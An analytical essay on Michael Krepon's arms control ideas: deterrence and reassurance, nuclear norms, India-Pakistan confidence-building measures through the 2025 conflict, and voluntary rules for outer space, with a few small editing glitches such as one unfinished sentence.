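# Michael Krepon's arms control ideas and the Stimson Center's approach to military AI

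## Deterrence and reassurance: the argument of "Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace"

Michael Krepon (1946–2022) was an American arms control analyst who spent his career looking for practical ways to make nuclear war less likely. In 1989 he and Barry Blechman founded the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that now also studies military AI. Krepon formed his ideas during the Cold War and set them out most fully in his last book, *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* (2021), a 640-page history of nuclear arms control. He argued there that preventing nuclear war required diplomacy as well as threats.

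Krepon came to arms control through the campaign against the Vietnam War. As he recounts in *My Story*, he organised students for three years and then went to work on Capitol Hill, where he helped his boss deny the US Army money for a new type of nerve gas weapon. Under President Jimmy Carter he ran an office in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which he remembered as the weakest part of the government dealing with nuclear dangers. The incoming Reagan administration asked him to leave. He spent a year at Princeton and six at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace before starting Stimson, with the motto "Pragmatic Steps toward Ideal Objectives". The motto fits how he is described in the Stimson Center's *Remembering Michael Krepon*, which credits him with early advocacy of abolishing nuclear weapons and includes a former official's recollection that he pressed for small steps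 governments had some chance of accepting.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The usual example is a missile submarine that would survive a surprise strike and could still fire back. Reassurance means taking steps to show a rival that one does not intend to attack or to seek a decisive advantage, as when President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert in 1991. Arms control means agreed limits or rules on weapons and military behaviour between states that remain rivals, such as New START, the 2010 treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. A confidence-building measure, or CBM, is an agreed practice that makes military activity easier to interpret correctly, such as advance notice of a missile test. A norm is a shared expectation about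 acceptable behaviour, whether or not it is written into law. For example, no nuclear-armed state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no treaty binds these states never to do so.

Krepon used "arms control" more loosely than this. In a passage quoted in Sutcliffe's review of *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* for Air University, the US Air Force's academic arm, he includes lines of communication, codes of conduct (written but voluntary rules), tacit understandings and political compacts alongside formal treaties, and calls them all diplomatic methods of reassurance. This breadth makes his history richer but his central claim harder to test.

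### The argument, premise by premise

Krepon starts with the danger of deterrence itself. A threat to retaliate works only if the other side believes it, so each side keeps forces ready to fire and looks for ways to make them more convincing. The rival sees this readiness but not the intentions behind it, and responds in kind. When missiles arrive within half an hour and whoever fires first gains an advantage, leaders in a crisis may fear that waiting is riskier than firing. In *How to Avoid Nuclear War* (2021), an essay drawn from the book, Krepon calls deterrence "dangerous by design" and says it brought American and Soviet arsenals in the tens of thousands, almost 2,000 nuclear tests, and weapons on high alert.

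Krepon uses 1983 to illustrate this premise. After a series of shocks that year, Reagan realised that a frightened Soviet leadership believed nuclear war was approaching, and Krepon dates his turn to diplomacy from that realisation. Historians dispute how close war was. Simon Miles, drawing on the archives of the Soviet Union's allies, has called the episode "the war scare that wasn't". Krepon's point withstands much of this revision because it depends on what Reagan concluded and did next.

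Krepon then argues that arms control supplied the missing reassurance. His best example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the Nixon administration and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against missiles. This left their own cities open to attack, but it also made each side less threatening to the other. A state that could block retaliation could strike first without suffering the consequences, so its rival would have to build enough extra missiles to get through. In Krepon's words, the treaty "codified national vulnerability", which removed this incentive to build more missiles and meant that neither side could plan to strike first and escape retaliation.

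The talks took years to begin. In a passage Krepon chose for Marshal Zeringue's 2021 blog post on the book, President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary press Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin to begin talks when they meet at a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Three later messages from Washington get no reply. The Soviet ambassador asks whether the United States would accept parity or wants superiority, and the secretary of state avoids answering.

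Krepon argued that deterrence and reassurance together prevented the use of nuclear weapons and eventually reduced their number. He pointed to a series of agreements that began under Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and continued under George H. W. Bush. The first, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, banned a whole class of land-based missiles. By Krepon's count, diplomacy cut the two superpowers' holdings by 85 percent. Heather Williams, who teaches arms control at King's College London, quotes him in her review, *A Call to Arms Control* (2022), as saying that deterrence helped create the conditions for the cuts, but that the cuts themselves came from treaty obligations. When the Soviet Union broke up, the American Nunn-Lugar programme helped secure and dismantle weapons left in the collapsing state. This is Krepon's clearest example of why deterrence was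 not enough, since threats of retaliation cannot guard poorly secured warheads.

The two governments then gave up much of this. President George W. Bush announced in 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. Vladimir Putin responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles carrying several warheads each. Such missiles are especially dangerous in a crisis because each can destroy several enemy missiles and is itself a tempting target, so both sides have a reason to shoot early. Krepon also blamed Russia. He wrote that Putin had begun the unravelling by disregarding a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and that Russia violated the INF Treaty before Donald Trump withdrew from it. A negotiator who spent six years trying to save the ABM Treaty recalls on the Stimson Center page that Krepon could not understand trading verifiable limits for untried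 defences.

I̶n̶ The ABM episode supports this last premise less well than the 1972 treaty supports the earlier one.

START II had never entered into force, so Russia lifted no working limit when it abandoned the treaty. In May 2002, after Bush had announced the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty but before it took effect, Washington and Moscow signed a treaty committing each to reduce its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Eric Edelman, a senior Pentagon official under Bush, points to that treaty in a 2021 paper for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA). He dates the steep decline in relations from 2003 and links it to the Iraq War and Putin's alarm at the popular uprisings in Georgia and Ukraine. Peter Huessy, a missile defence advocate who reviewed Krepon's book critically, rejects the trade-off between missile defences and warhead cuts and wants both.

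### From treaties to norms

By the time the book came out, Krepon no longer expected major treaties. China's build-up had turned a two-sided contest into a three-sided one, the US Senate had become hostile to treaties, and a new president could withdraw from agreements a predecessor had signed. In an interview summarised in The National Interest's *Shifting to a Norms-Based Approach to International Arms Control*, he said that the field's successes now came from norms rather than treaties. He said that with a norm "you can win every day", since every day without a mushroom cloud is a victory.

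Krepon named three norms: no use of nuclear weapons in war, no nuclear testing, and no new nuclear-armed states. He wanted governments to uphold all three through 2045, the hundredth anniversary of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An earlier version, in a July 2017 blog post that the Stimson Center republished, had only the first two. In that post, Krepon credited the idea to his friend Lew Dunn, who imagined a world in which nuclear weapons still existed but were no longer useful as tools of statecraft. Readers sometimes confuse the first norm with "no first use", a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. *Is the Nuclear Win-Win Strategy Reconceptualization Coming Back on the Rails?* (2025), a review from the Russian institute PIR Center, describes it this way. Krepon meant no use by anyone, and he cared more about the record of non-use than about declared doctrine.

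Krepon argued that norms against using and testing nuclear weapons could shrink arsenals. A weapon nobody fires or tests is little help in bullying anyone. It can deter the worst case and not much else, and he expected governments to notice, slowly, that they were paying for usefulness that did not exist. Testing mattered because a government that tests a weapon declares that it has a military purpose. He thought both norms could last because the consequences for a leader who broke them would be so severe. The first leader to use a nuclear weapon after 1945 would live in infamy, and a major power that resumed testing would prompt its rivals to test too.

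Krepon counted four linked rivalries: the United States and Russia, the United States and China, China and India, and India and Pakistan. He hoped these links could also help arms control. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would outlaw all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. China has said it will ratify once the US Senate consents, India is waiting for China, and Pakistan is waiting for India. Krepon suggested that the Senate could consent on condition that the United States, China, India and Pakistan deposit their ratifications together.

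Krepon proposed a new forum of seven states: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Britain and France. He left out Israel and North Korea because he thought including them would cause more trouble than it was worth. The existing Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members and procedures that reward blocking. Members of the new forum would discuss risk reduction and norms. They could not formally raise bilateral disputes, but could discuss them outside the sessions. They might begin by affirming Reagan and Gorbachev's joint declaration of 1985 that nobody can win a nuclear war, so nobody should ever fight one. Much later they might try a "build-down", in which each state reduces its arsenal as it modernises it. Krepon ranked codes of conduct for forces operating close together well ahead of warhead counts, which fits his earlier work on South Asia and outer space. He conceded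 that the plan sounded "wildly optimistic".

### Did arms control keep the peace?

We cannot test how the Cold War would have gone without the treaties. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that, despite many confident theories, we do not know why there has never been a thermonuclear war. A simpler explanation than Krepon's, that fear of escalation restrains nuclear powers, fits the same record. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, holds this view and offers Ukraine as evidence because Putin, though he takes risks, has not attacked a country under American nuclear protection. On this view, arms control is useful, but deterrence is the main reason nuclear powers show restraint.

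Edelman makes the broader sceptical case. His paper came out in September 2021, a few weeks before Krepon's book, so he was not responding to the book, though he cites a blog post in which Krepon looked back on a "golden age" of arms control. He relies on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that the states most in need of arms control are the least able to agree on it, because the quarrel that made them arm also prevents agreement. Gray wrote that countries arm for political reasons and "do not fight because they are armed".

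According to Edelman, Nixon wanted arms limits in 1972 largely because the Vietnam War was draining American resources, and the deep cuts of the late 1980s and early 1990s came once the dispute over control of Europe had mostly faded. He says the talks often ratified weapons programmes that officials on both sides were pursuing anyway. He prefers the precedent of the naval treaties of 1921–22, which slowed a battleship race for a time and came with a political agreement meant to keep the powers from fighting over China. But the competition moved into the types of ship and aircraft the treaties left out, and the system collapsed in the 1930s.

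This argument is strong on arms races but weaker against Krepon, whose main claim was about nuclear use. Edelman, though a sceptic, finds the case for arms control "arguably more compelling" where it reduces the pressure to strike first in a crisis. He notes that after Washington and Moscow set up their hotline, the close calls of 1973 and 1983 ended without nuclear war, but this does not show that the hotline was the reason.

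Sutcliffe's objection does more damage, I think it is fair to say, than

Sutcliffe observes that Krepon relied on memoirs, newspapers, congressional records and interviews, and made little use of archives from any country. The book therefore explains American motives much better than foreign ones. This weakens its argument about reassurance, because a historian can't show that the ABM Treaty calmed Soviet planners without knowing what those planners thought. Sutcliffe also finds that Krepon underrates the part that newer nuclear powers played in decisions to leave treaties. He nonetheless ends close to Krepon's own position, crediting both arms controllers and practitioners of deterrence for the long record of non-use of nuclear weapons.

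Williams admires the book but doubts its central hope. She thinks arms control reflects geopolitics more than it shapes it. In her view, norms need champions and a favourable security environment, and in early 2022 she saw neither. She also did not expect norms that appeal to Western democracies to take hold automatically in Russia or China. Krepon's maxim that the easiest arms races to stop are the ones that have not begun may be true in theory, she writes, but the superpowers failed to stop multiple-warhead missiles, and she expects similar reluctance to limit newer technologies, including AI.

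Krepon had answers to some of this. Williams quotes him accepting that the nuclear peace depends on relations between the rivals. Krepon's history also includes cases that are awkward for Gray's argument. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the two countries signed the ABM Treaty during the Vietnam War. Both times, the two governments had yet to settle their quarrel. He also argued that the first President Bush could conclude so many agreements so quickly because negotiators had two decades of practice. A thaw in relations gives governments the chance to cut their arsenals, but they still need people who know how to count the warheads and verify the cuts.

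That supports a modest version of the thesis, that arms control made crises somewhat less likely to run out of control and turned good relations into verified cuts. The bolder version, that deterrence alone would have failed, remains unproven. Krepon's broad definition of arms control makes this version harder to test. If a telephone line and a tacit understanding both count, there was hardly a year of the Cold War without arms control to use as a comparison.

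### The treaties and the norms in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, 2026). The Trump administration wants any replacement to include China. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement, and by August there was no dialogue at all. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started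 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

The norm against testing is under more strain than at any time since Krepon named it. In the autumn of 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, but the meaning of the order was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia also threatened to resume testing, and that Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny.

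So far the threats have not led to an announced nuclear explosion. North Korea last tested in 2017, according to Hall's *30 years later* (2026), and India and Pakistan stopped in 1998. The test ban treaty now has 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *A Treaty Untested by Time* (2026), but is still not in force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Around the start of October 2026, the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect "decoupled" nuclear tests, in which a large underground cavity muffles the blast. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) explains that the aim is to detect the kind of secret testing China allegedly conducts. In 2021, Krepon complained about politicians who worry about suspicious experiments abroad while opposing the treaty that would let inspectors visit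 the site.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) remains in force, but its 2026 review conference failed, as the previous two had. Chatham House (2026) warned in May that the treaty's future could be in jeopardy. Iran, which Krepon called the severe test of the nonproliferation norm, has since been at war with the United States. He had foreseen the choice between diplomacy and military strikes, and accepted strikes as a way to uphold the norm if diplomacy broke down.

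No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but a workshop summary from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025), an American weapons laboratory, reports that many now doubt the taboo will survive until 2045. That is also Krepon's target date.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Krepon wanted his forum to begin with this sentence, which dates from Reagan and Gorbachev's meeting 41 years earlier, as Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. All five permanent members of the UN Security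 Council had affirmed the same sentence in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Shenzhen summit did not include India or Pakistan, which Krepon had included in his forum because they had no effective channel of their own.

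## Confidence-building and nuclear risk reduction between India and Pakistan

Krepon applied his second idea, confidence-building, mainly to India and Pakistan. The two countries have fought several wars since 1947, most of them over the divided territory of Kashmir, and both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Krepon thought they were unlikely to sign arms treaties like those between Washington and Moscow, but believed they could accept smaller steps. They have agreed to several, and have kept to some during armed conflict but neglected others when those were most needed.

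### How the measures work

Tanks gathering near a border for training look much like tanks gathering for an invasion. A neighbour that fears an invasion moves its own tanks forward, which gives the first country reason to fear one too. This happened in the winter of 1986–87, when India held a very large exercise called Brasstacks and Pakistan moved its reserves in response. The two governments had to negotiate a pullback, and its terms included removing mines and lowering the readiness of both navies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India, Pakistan to Cut Forces on Border*.

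India and Pakistan signed an agreement in April 1991 to prevent a repeat. The *Agreement on Advance Notice on Military Exercises, Maneuvers and Troop Movements* (1991), the official text as reprinted by the Stimson Center, requires each side to give notice of large exercises, avoid holding them close to the other and not point its main force across the border. Commanders who know the place and dates in advance can compare them with what they see, and they have less reason to mobilise if the two match.

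A missile can cross from one country to the other in minutes, so a test leaves the other side little time to think. The 2005 *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles* therefore requires at least three days' notice before a five-day launch window opens. The official text, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, also requires launch sites to be at least 40 km from the border and planned impact areas at least 75 km from it, and it bars planned flight paths from crossing the border.

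A hotline doesn't require either side to disclose anything in advance. It lets one side ask about something alarming and the other explain it, but it only helps if someone calls and the listener believes the answer. The busiest hotline between India and Pakistan links the two armies' directors general of military operations.

Confidence-building measures do not require goodwill. Krepon (1998) argued in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking* that rivals can adopt them without having the same motives or equal forces, as long as each sees some value in the step for itself and the step does not make matters worse. Even a breach can be useful, because an army that ignores the agreed rules gives the other side grounds to raise its alert. A general who distrusts the enemy can support notification for this reason.

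Confidence-building covers much more than soldiers and missiles. India and Pakistan once agreed to exchange military bands and send out joint mountaineering expeditions. Six months after the 1998 nuclear tests, the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk-Reduction Measures in Southern Asia* (1998) called for more attention to the confidence-building measures that deal directly with nuclear danger. These measures do not limit weapons. A notification rule, for example, lets a state build and test as many missiles as it likes if it gives warning.

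Krepon thought limits on nuclear arsenals were unachievable because, as he wrote in *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2001), India, Pakistan and China were unlikely to agree on either equal or formally unequal arsenals and lacked the means to check one another's compliance.

### Three stages

Krepon arranged confidence-building measures in three stages. The first, conflict avoidance, includes hotlines between local commanders, notice of military exercises and no-fly zones. It takes little political will, because prudent leaders do not want to stumble into war. The second, confidence-building proper, requires leaders to take political risks for reconciliation, such as inviting foreign observers to exercises or settling minor border disputes. In the third, strengthening the peace, former enemies might limit the size of their exercises and let each other's observers into garrisons at short notice.

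Krepon did not think the first stage led automatically to the second. Egypt and Israel reached the second stage when President Anwar Sadat flew to Jerusalem, and the superpowers reached it when Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. In both cases, earlier measures had helped keep the peace until a leader was ready to take the risk. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programmes to each other only after civilian governments had replaced military ones.

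Krepon wrote in 1998 that Kashmir kept India and Pakistan stuck between war and peace. Pakistan had postponed confidence-building measures involving bands and mountaineers, which its officials by then considered cosmetic and politically damaging, but leaders in both countries still saw value in avoiding accidental war. Krepon called buying time "a neutral profession" because leaders could use the time for diplomacy or to prepare for the next war.

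### What Stimson did

By Krepon's account on the Stimson Center's website, Stimson began working in South Asia in 1992, offering India and Pakistan a menu of Cold War confidence-building measures to adapt. Krepon and Gagné (2001), in *The Stability–Instability Paradox*, date the work from 1991. Many people saw the measures as a Western imposition and insisted that their countries would not repeat the superpowers' nuclear excesses. They also objected that the Line of Control, the military boundary dividing Kashmir, was nothing like the German frontier where tank armies had faced each other.

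Stimson held workshops in the region for officials, officers and journalists, commissioned papers and ran an internet forum. It also organised Track II meetings, unofficial talks where experts and former officials of rival states can explore ideas before their governments are ready to. By the time Krepon wrote his account, more than 70 visiting fellows from India and Pakistan had worked at Stimson. The centre had also started South Asian Voices, a website for younger analysts, and brought Indian and Pakistani bloggers to Washington in pairs. Krepon was planning a free online course on the region's nuclear issues, which Stimson later launched as Nuclear South Asia. The fellowships continued after his death. The Stimson Center's *Southern Asia's Security Landscape* (2024) records an event where visiting fellows presented research on subjects including nuclear risk reduction and the sharing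 of the Indus rivers.

The dates contradict Krepon's claim that Stimson had "midwifed" every measure India and Pakistan agreed to. The two governments signed their pact against attacking nuclear facilities in 1988, a year before Stimson existed. In April 1991, when Stimson's South Asia programme had barely begun, they agreed to notify each other of military exercises. Their military hotline goes back to the aftermath of their 1971 war.

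Krepon has a better claim to have influenced the later agreements. In 2001 he predicted that a deal on missile-test notices was within reach, and India and Pakistan signed one in 2005. But he based the prediction on the overlap between the two governments' positions, and they had already promised such notices in a memorandum signed at Lahore in February 1999. Both the 2005 agreement and the 2007 *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* refer to that memorandum. Stimson can show that it trained analysts on both sides and introduced them to one another, but it is much harder to trace a clause of any agreement to its work.

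Krepon conceded that the region had not become safer. In *Disengagement Milestones* (2004), a review of a book by Krepon, the Indian strategist Raja Menon wrote more bluntly that Stimson's hopes for a growing series of measures had not come true.

### The agreements and their gaps

| Agreement | What each side must do | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attack on nuclear facilities (signed 1988, in force 1991) | Refrain from damaging the other's facilities; exchange lists of their locations every 1 January | Incomplete lists, no inspections, unclear on cyberattacks |
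| Notice of military exercises (1991) | Announce large exercises and keep them away from the border | Cannot stop a deliberate mobilisation |
| Foreign secretaries' hotline (2004) | Keep a direct line between the two senior diplomats | Unused in any known crisis |
| Notice of ballistic missile tests (2005) | Give three days' notice and keep the flight path away from the border | Omits cruise missiles; no monitoring |
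| Nuclear weapons accidents (2007) | Report at once an accident that could spread fallout or risk nuclear war | Omits accidents in civilian nuclear programmes |

The oldest nuclear agreement between India and Pakistan, the 1988 Non-Attack Agreement, has the best record. Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, call it the only instrument the two countries have implemented without fail, and contrast it with Russia's attack on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2022. Pakistan in particular had feared a surprise attack on its nuclear sites, and the agreement forbids each country from taking part, even indirectly, in an attack on the other's (NTI, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, 1988).

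*Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), a Stimson Center policy memo by an individual analyst, points out that the lists leave out newly built facilities. Other analysts assume that they also omit sites connected with nuclear weapons. Compliance with the missile agreement is even less consistent. India gave no notice of a submarine-launched test in 2016, and both countries have failed to announce tests of short-range missiles.

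The memo recommends a regular review of all these measures and says no mechanism for one exists, but the 2005 agreement already requires yearly consultations on how it is working. As of 2024, however, Indian and Pakistani experts had not held nuclear talks since December 2012.

The accidents agreement remains untested, since neither country has reported an accident of the kind it covers. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) records the agreement's renewal for 2017–2022.

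### The stability-instability paradox

All these measures guard against a war that neither side wants, but they do less to restrain a leader who wants a small war and counts on nuclear weapons to keep it small. Western strategists noticed this problem in the 1950s and later called it the stability-instability paradox. If both sides dread nuclear war, each may feel freer to cause trouble below that level.

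In 2004, Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* divided the paradox into two claims, that nuclear weapons increase tension between rivals and that the rivals will still avoid a major war. Krepon thought South Asia had amply confirmed the first. Pakistan's active support for militants in Kashmir had coincided with its acquisition of a covert nuclear capability. In 1999, Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control and occupied heights above Kargil. An official Indian inquiry concluded that the nuclear tests might have ruled out a major war, but only up to a threshold, and that Pakistan had exploited the room for conflict below it. Krepon thought it was too early to judge the second claim and attributed much of the restraint until then to luck.

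Krepon thought the paradox made risk reduction more urgent. Messages had to get through, and the people receiving them had to believe them and interpret them correctly. He wrote that better hotlines would help, but that it mattered more for the two governments to give up brinkmanship.

The paradox also gives each government a reason to resist. Toby Dalton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explained India's difficulty in *What's the Future of CBMs in South Asia?* (2016). If India agreed not to retaliate militarily for militant attacks, it would give up a threat before Pakistan had shown that it would demobilise the groups responsible.

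In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, Kapur (2005) points out that if the stability-instability paradox holds, making nuclear escalation less likely could make smaller conflicts more likely. He doubts that the paradox explains South Asia, however. He argues that Pakistan took risks because the possibility of escalation restrained India's stronger conventional forces and brought in foreign mediators. On this view, reducing the nuclear danger would leave Pakistan less protected when it takes such risks. The two accounts predict opposite effects, but in both, risk reduction changes how far each side can go in a smaller conflict. That may be why the two governments have mostly limited it to measures that require them to give up little.

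### The BrahMos launch of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile flew into Pakistan and came down at Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India said it had fired the missile by accident during routine maintenance.

The nuclear agreements barely applied. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, which rockets launch into a high arc, but not cruise missiles, which fly under power like aircraft. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons. Both countries had hotlines, but neither used them. According to *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024), an essay from the Stimson Center's South Asian Voices, Pakistani officials complained that India had stayed silent for more than 24 hours. Pakistan's military spokesman nonetheless described the missile as certainly unarmed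 and left India to explain. A ceasefire along the Line of Control had held for a year, which helped.

According to the Stimson Center memo, notice of cruise missile tests would have left Pakistan better prepared. This is doubtful because, by India's account, there was no test to announce. A phone call from India could hardly have arrived before the missile, but it could have let Pakistani commanders know that the launch was a mistake before they decided how to respond. In a tense week, that might have prevented a retaliatory strike.

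No new agreement followed. The Stimson Center essay attributes this to India's incentives. India dismissed the officers involved and reviewed its procedures, and a joint measure would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism. India also presents its cruise missiles as non-nuclear, a position that would be harder to maintain if it accepted the same rules for them as for its ballistic missiles. Krepon had hoped that brushes with disaster would lead rivals to negotiate, as the Cuban missile crisis did and as Kargil and the ten-month military standoff of 2002 seemed to have done. The BrahMos accident ended too quietly to have that effect.

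### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, and Pakistan, as ThePrint reported, claimed the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. On 3 May Pakistan test-fired a short-range ballistic missile. A year earlier, the Stimson Center memo had noted that neither country tested missiles after the Mumbai attacks of 2008 or the Balakot crisis of 2019, and suggested that both had learned some caution. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan, and the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft.

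Most of the measures did not apply to India's attack. India attacked deliberately and announced it, so there was no accident to explain, and the rules on exercises and missile tests do not govern combat. The non-attack agreement did apply. India's air force denied rumours that it had hit a suspected nuclear site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign of a radiation release from any Pakistani facility. This is consistent with compliance, but it does not show that the agreement restrained either government, because both had other good reasons not to bomb a reactor.

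India and Pakistan arranged the ceasefire over their military hotline. India's director general of military operations said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart on 7 May but was rebuffed. On 10 May the Pakistani officer called, and the two agreed to stop firing that afternoon. The hotline was available throughout, but it could not end the fighting until both governments wanted to stop. President Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it, while India maintains that the two militaries settled it directly. Krepon had warned in 2004 that Washington might become less able to broker an end to each new crisis.

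India also fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistan again, this time deliberately. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one flying towards an air base near Rawalpindi carried a nuclear warhead. Neither test notices nor a phone call can help much in that time. A verified ban on putting nuclear warheads on such missiles might help, but Krepon did not expect the two countries to accept limits on weapons.

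After the 2002 standoff both governments claimed success, and Krepon feared this would encourage them to try brinkmanship again. Much the same happened in 2025. India's government presented its strikes as the new model for responding to terrorism, while an essay in South Asian Voices (2025) praised Pakistan's "calibrated response".

### Empty ritual, or rivalry by other means?

In one of the harshest criticisms of confidence-building measures (CBMs) between India and Pakistan, Krepon himself wrote in 2001 that the two countries tended to negotiate them after a crisis and lose interest once it had passed. He thought they negotiated mainly to assure foreigners that they could manage their differences. The official talks of December 2011 and December 2012 fit this description. They were cordial, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), but produced no new agreements. *Reinvigorating South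 Asian Nuclear Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (Saalman and Topychkanov, 2021) cites a diagnosis of "CBM fatigue" in the region.

Advance notice of a missile test can convey some information even when it is a ritual. The Stimson Center memo notes that when a government gives notice during a crisis, the other side learns that it is still keeping its obligations.

Others suspect that confidence-building is a way of continuing the rivalry. Krepon acknowledged the fear that a first step might be a Trojan horse. Some South Asians worried that nuclear measures would gradually lead them into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which neither country has signed. He replied that each government keeps a veto, so only measures that serve both will survive, and a first step that proves worthless will not lead to a second. This is a good answer to the fear of a trap, but it also helps explain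 the ritual, because measures that both governments accept tend not to constrain either very much.

The Stimson Center memo accepts much of the criticism and proposes that India and Pakistan resume talks limited to nuclear measures, regularly review their existing agreements and use their hotlines, with agreed crisis procedures and joint exercises to practise them. Later they might add verification and set up nuclear risk-reduction centres like those Washington and Moscow created. The weak point is keeping nuclear talks separate from the wider dispute. Krepon called for this in 2001, but the two governments have rarely managed it for long.

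Procedures for using the hotlines look more achievable, because they would not require either side to compromise on Kashmir. Jaffery and Wheeler, in *Why a hotline is needed to help bring India and Pakistan back*, urge both governments to stop treating such channels as concessions or signs of weakness. If Indian officers had been under standing orders in March 2022 to telephone Pakistan as soon as a missile went astray, nobody in New Delhi would have had to decide whether calling looked weak.

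## A voluntary code of conduct for outer space

Krepon's third idea was that voluntary rules can restrain dangerous military behaviour where treaties are not achievable. He pushed hardest for such rules in outer space, where he wanted governments to adopt a code of conduct. Governments discussed one for eight years without adopting it, but in 2022 the United States took up a small part of the idea on its own.

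### The trouble with banning space weapons

Satellites carry financial transactions, guide drivers and give armies early warning of an attack. They also follow predictable paths, so anyone who can track them can aim at them. Krepon wrote in E-International Relations' *Space Diplomacy and an International Code of Conduct* that satellites are far easier to damage than to defend. Anti-satellite (ASAT) weapons are built to damage, disable or destroy satellites, but ballistic missiles and missile defence interceptors can also destroy them. In 1962 a single American nuclear test harmed six satellites, four of them American.

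A missile that hits a satellite leaves debris, which in low orbit travels about ten times as fast as a rifle bullet. An American test in 1985 made about 300 pieces large enough to track, and one of them came within a mile of the International Space Station 14 years later. China's test of January 2007 produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to *Focus Issue*, a 2025 briefing from the Secure World Foundation, which works to keep space usable.

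A treaty against space weapons would have to define them. A ban on everything that can hit a satellite would cover missile defences and long-range missiles, which the major powers will not give up, while a ban on only purpose-built weapons would leave most of the danger in place. According to the Stimson Center's *Space*, American and Soviet negotiators tried to reach a treaty during the Carter administration but failed because they could not define space weapons or verify a ban on them. Krepon expected any new treaty to take many years, and he doubted that the US Senate would accept it.

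### Space assurance

Krepon proposed a posture he called "space assurance", which meant keeping satellites usable by avoiding dangerous military activities in space. He contrasted it with the dominance that advocates of space weapons in Washington wanted. Krepon and Heller (2004) argued in *A Model Code of Conduct for Space Assurance* that pursuing dominance would push the United States into starting a war. If one state stationed weapons near a rival's satellites, the rival would do the same, and each would have to shoot first or risk losing satellites it needed. A state set on dominance could not accept that risk, so it would have to destroy the rival's weapons on the ground or on their way up.

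The superpowers tested anti-satellite weapons 53 times during the Cold War, by the essay's count, but never attacked each other's satellites. Both knew that a war in space would lead to nuclear war. Krepon wanted to keep this deterrence and add rules to it, as he also wanted for nuclear weapons. His argument is strongest against weapons that smash satellites. Jamming a satellite's signals leaves no debris, so a state might seek an advantage that way without the same pressure to shoot first.

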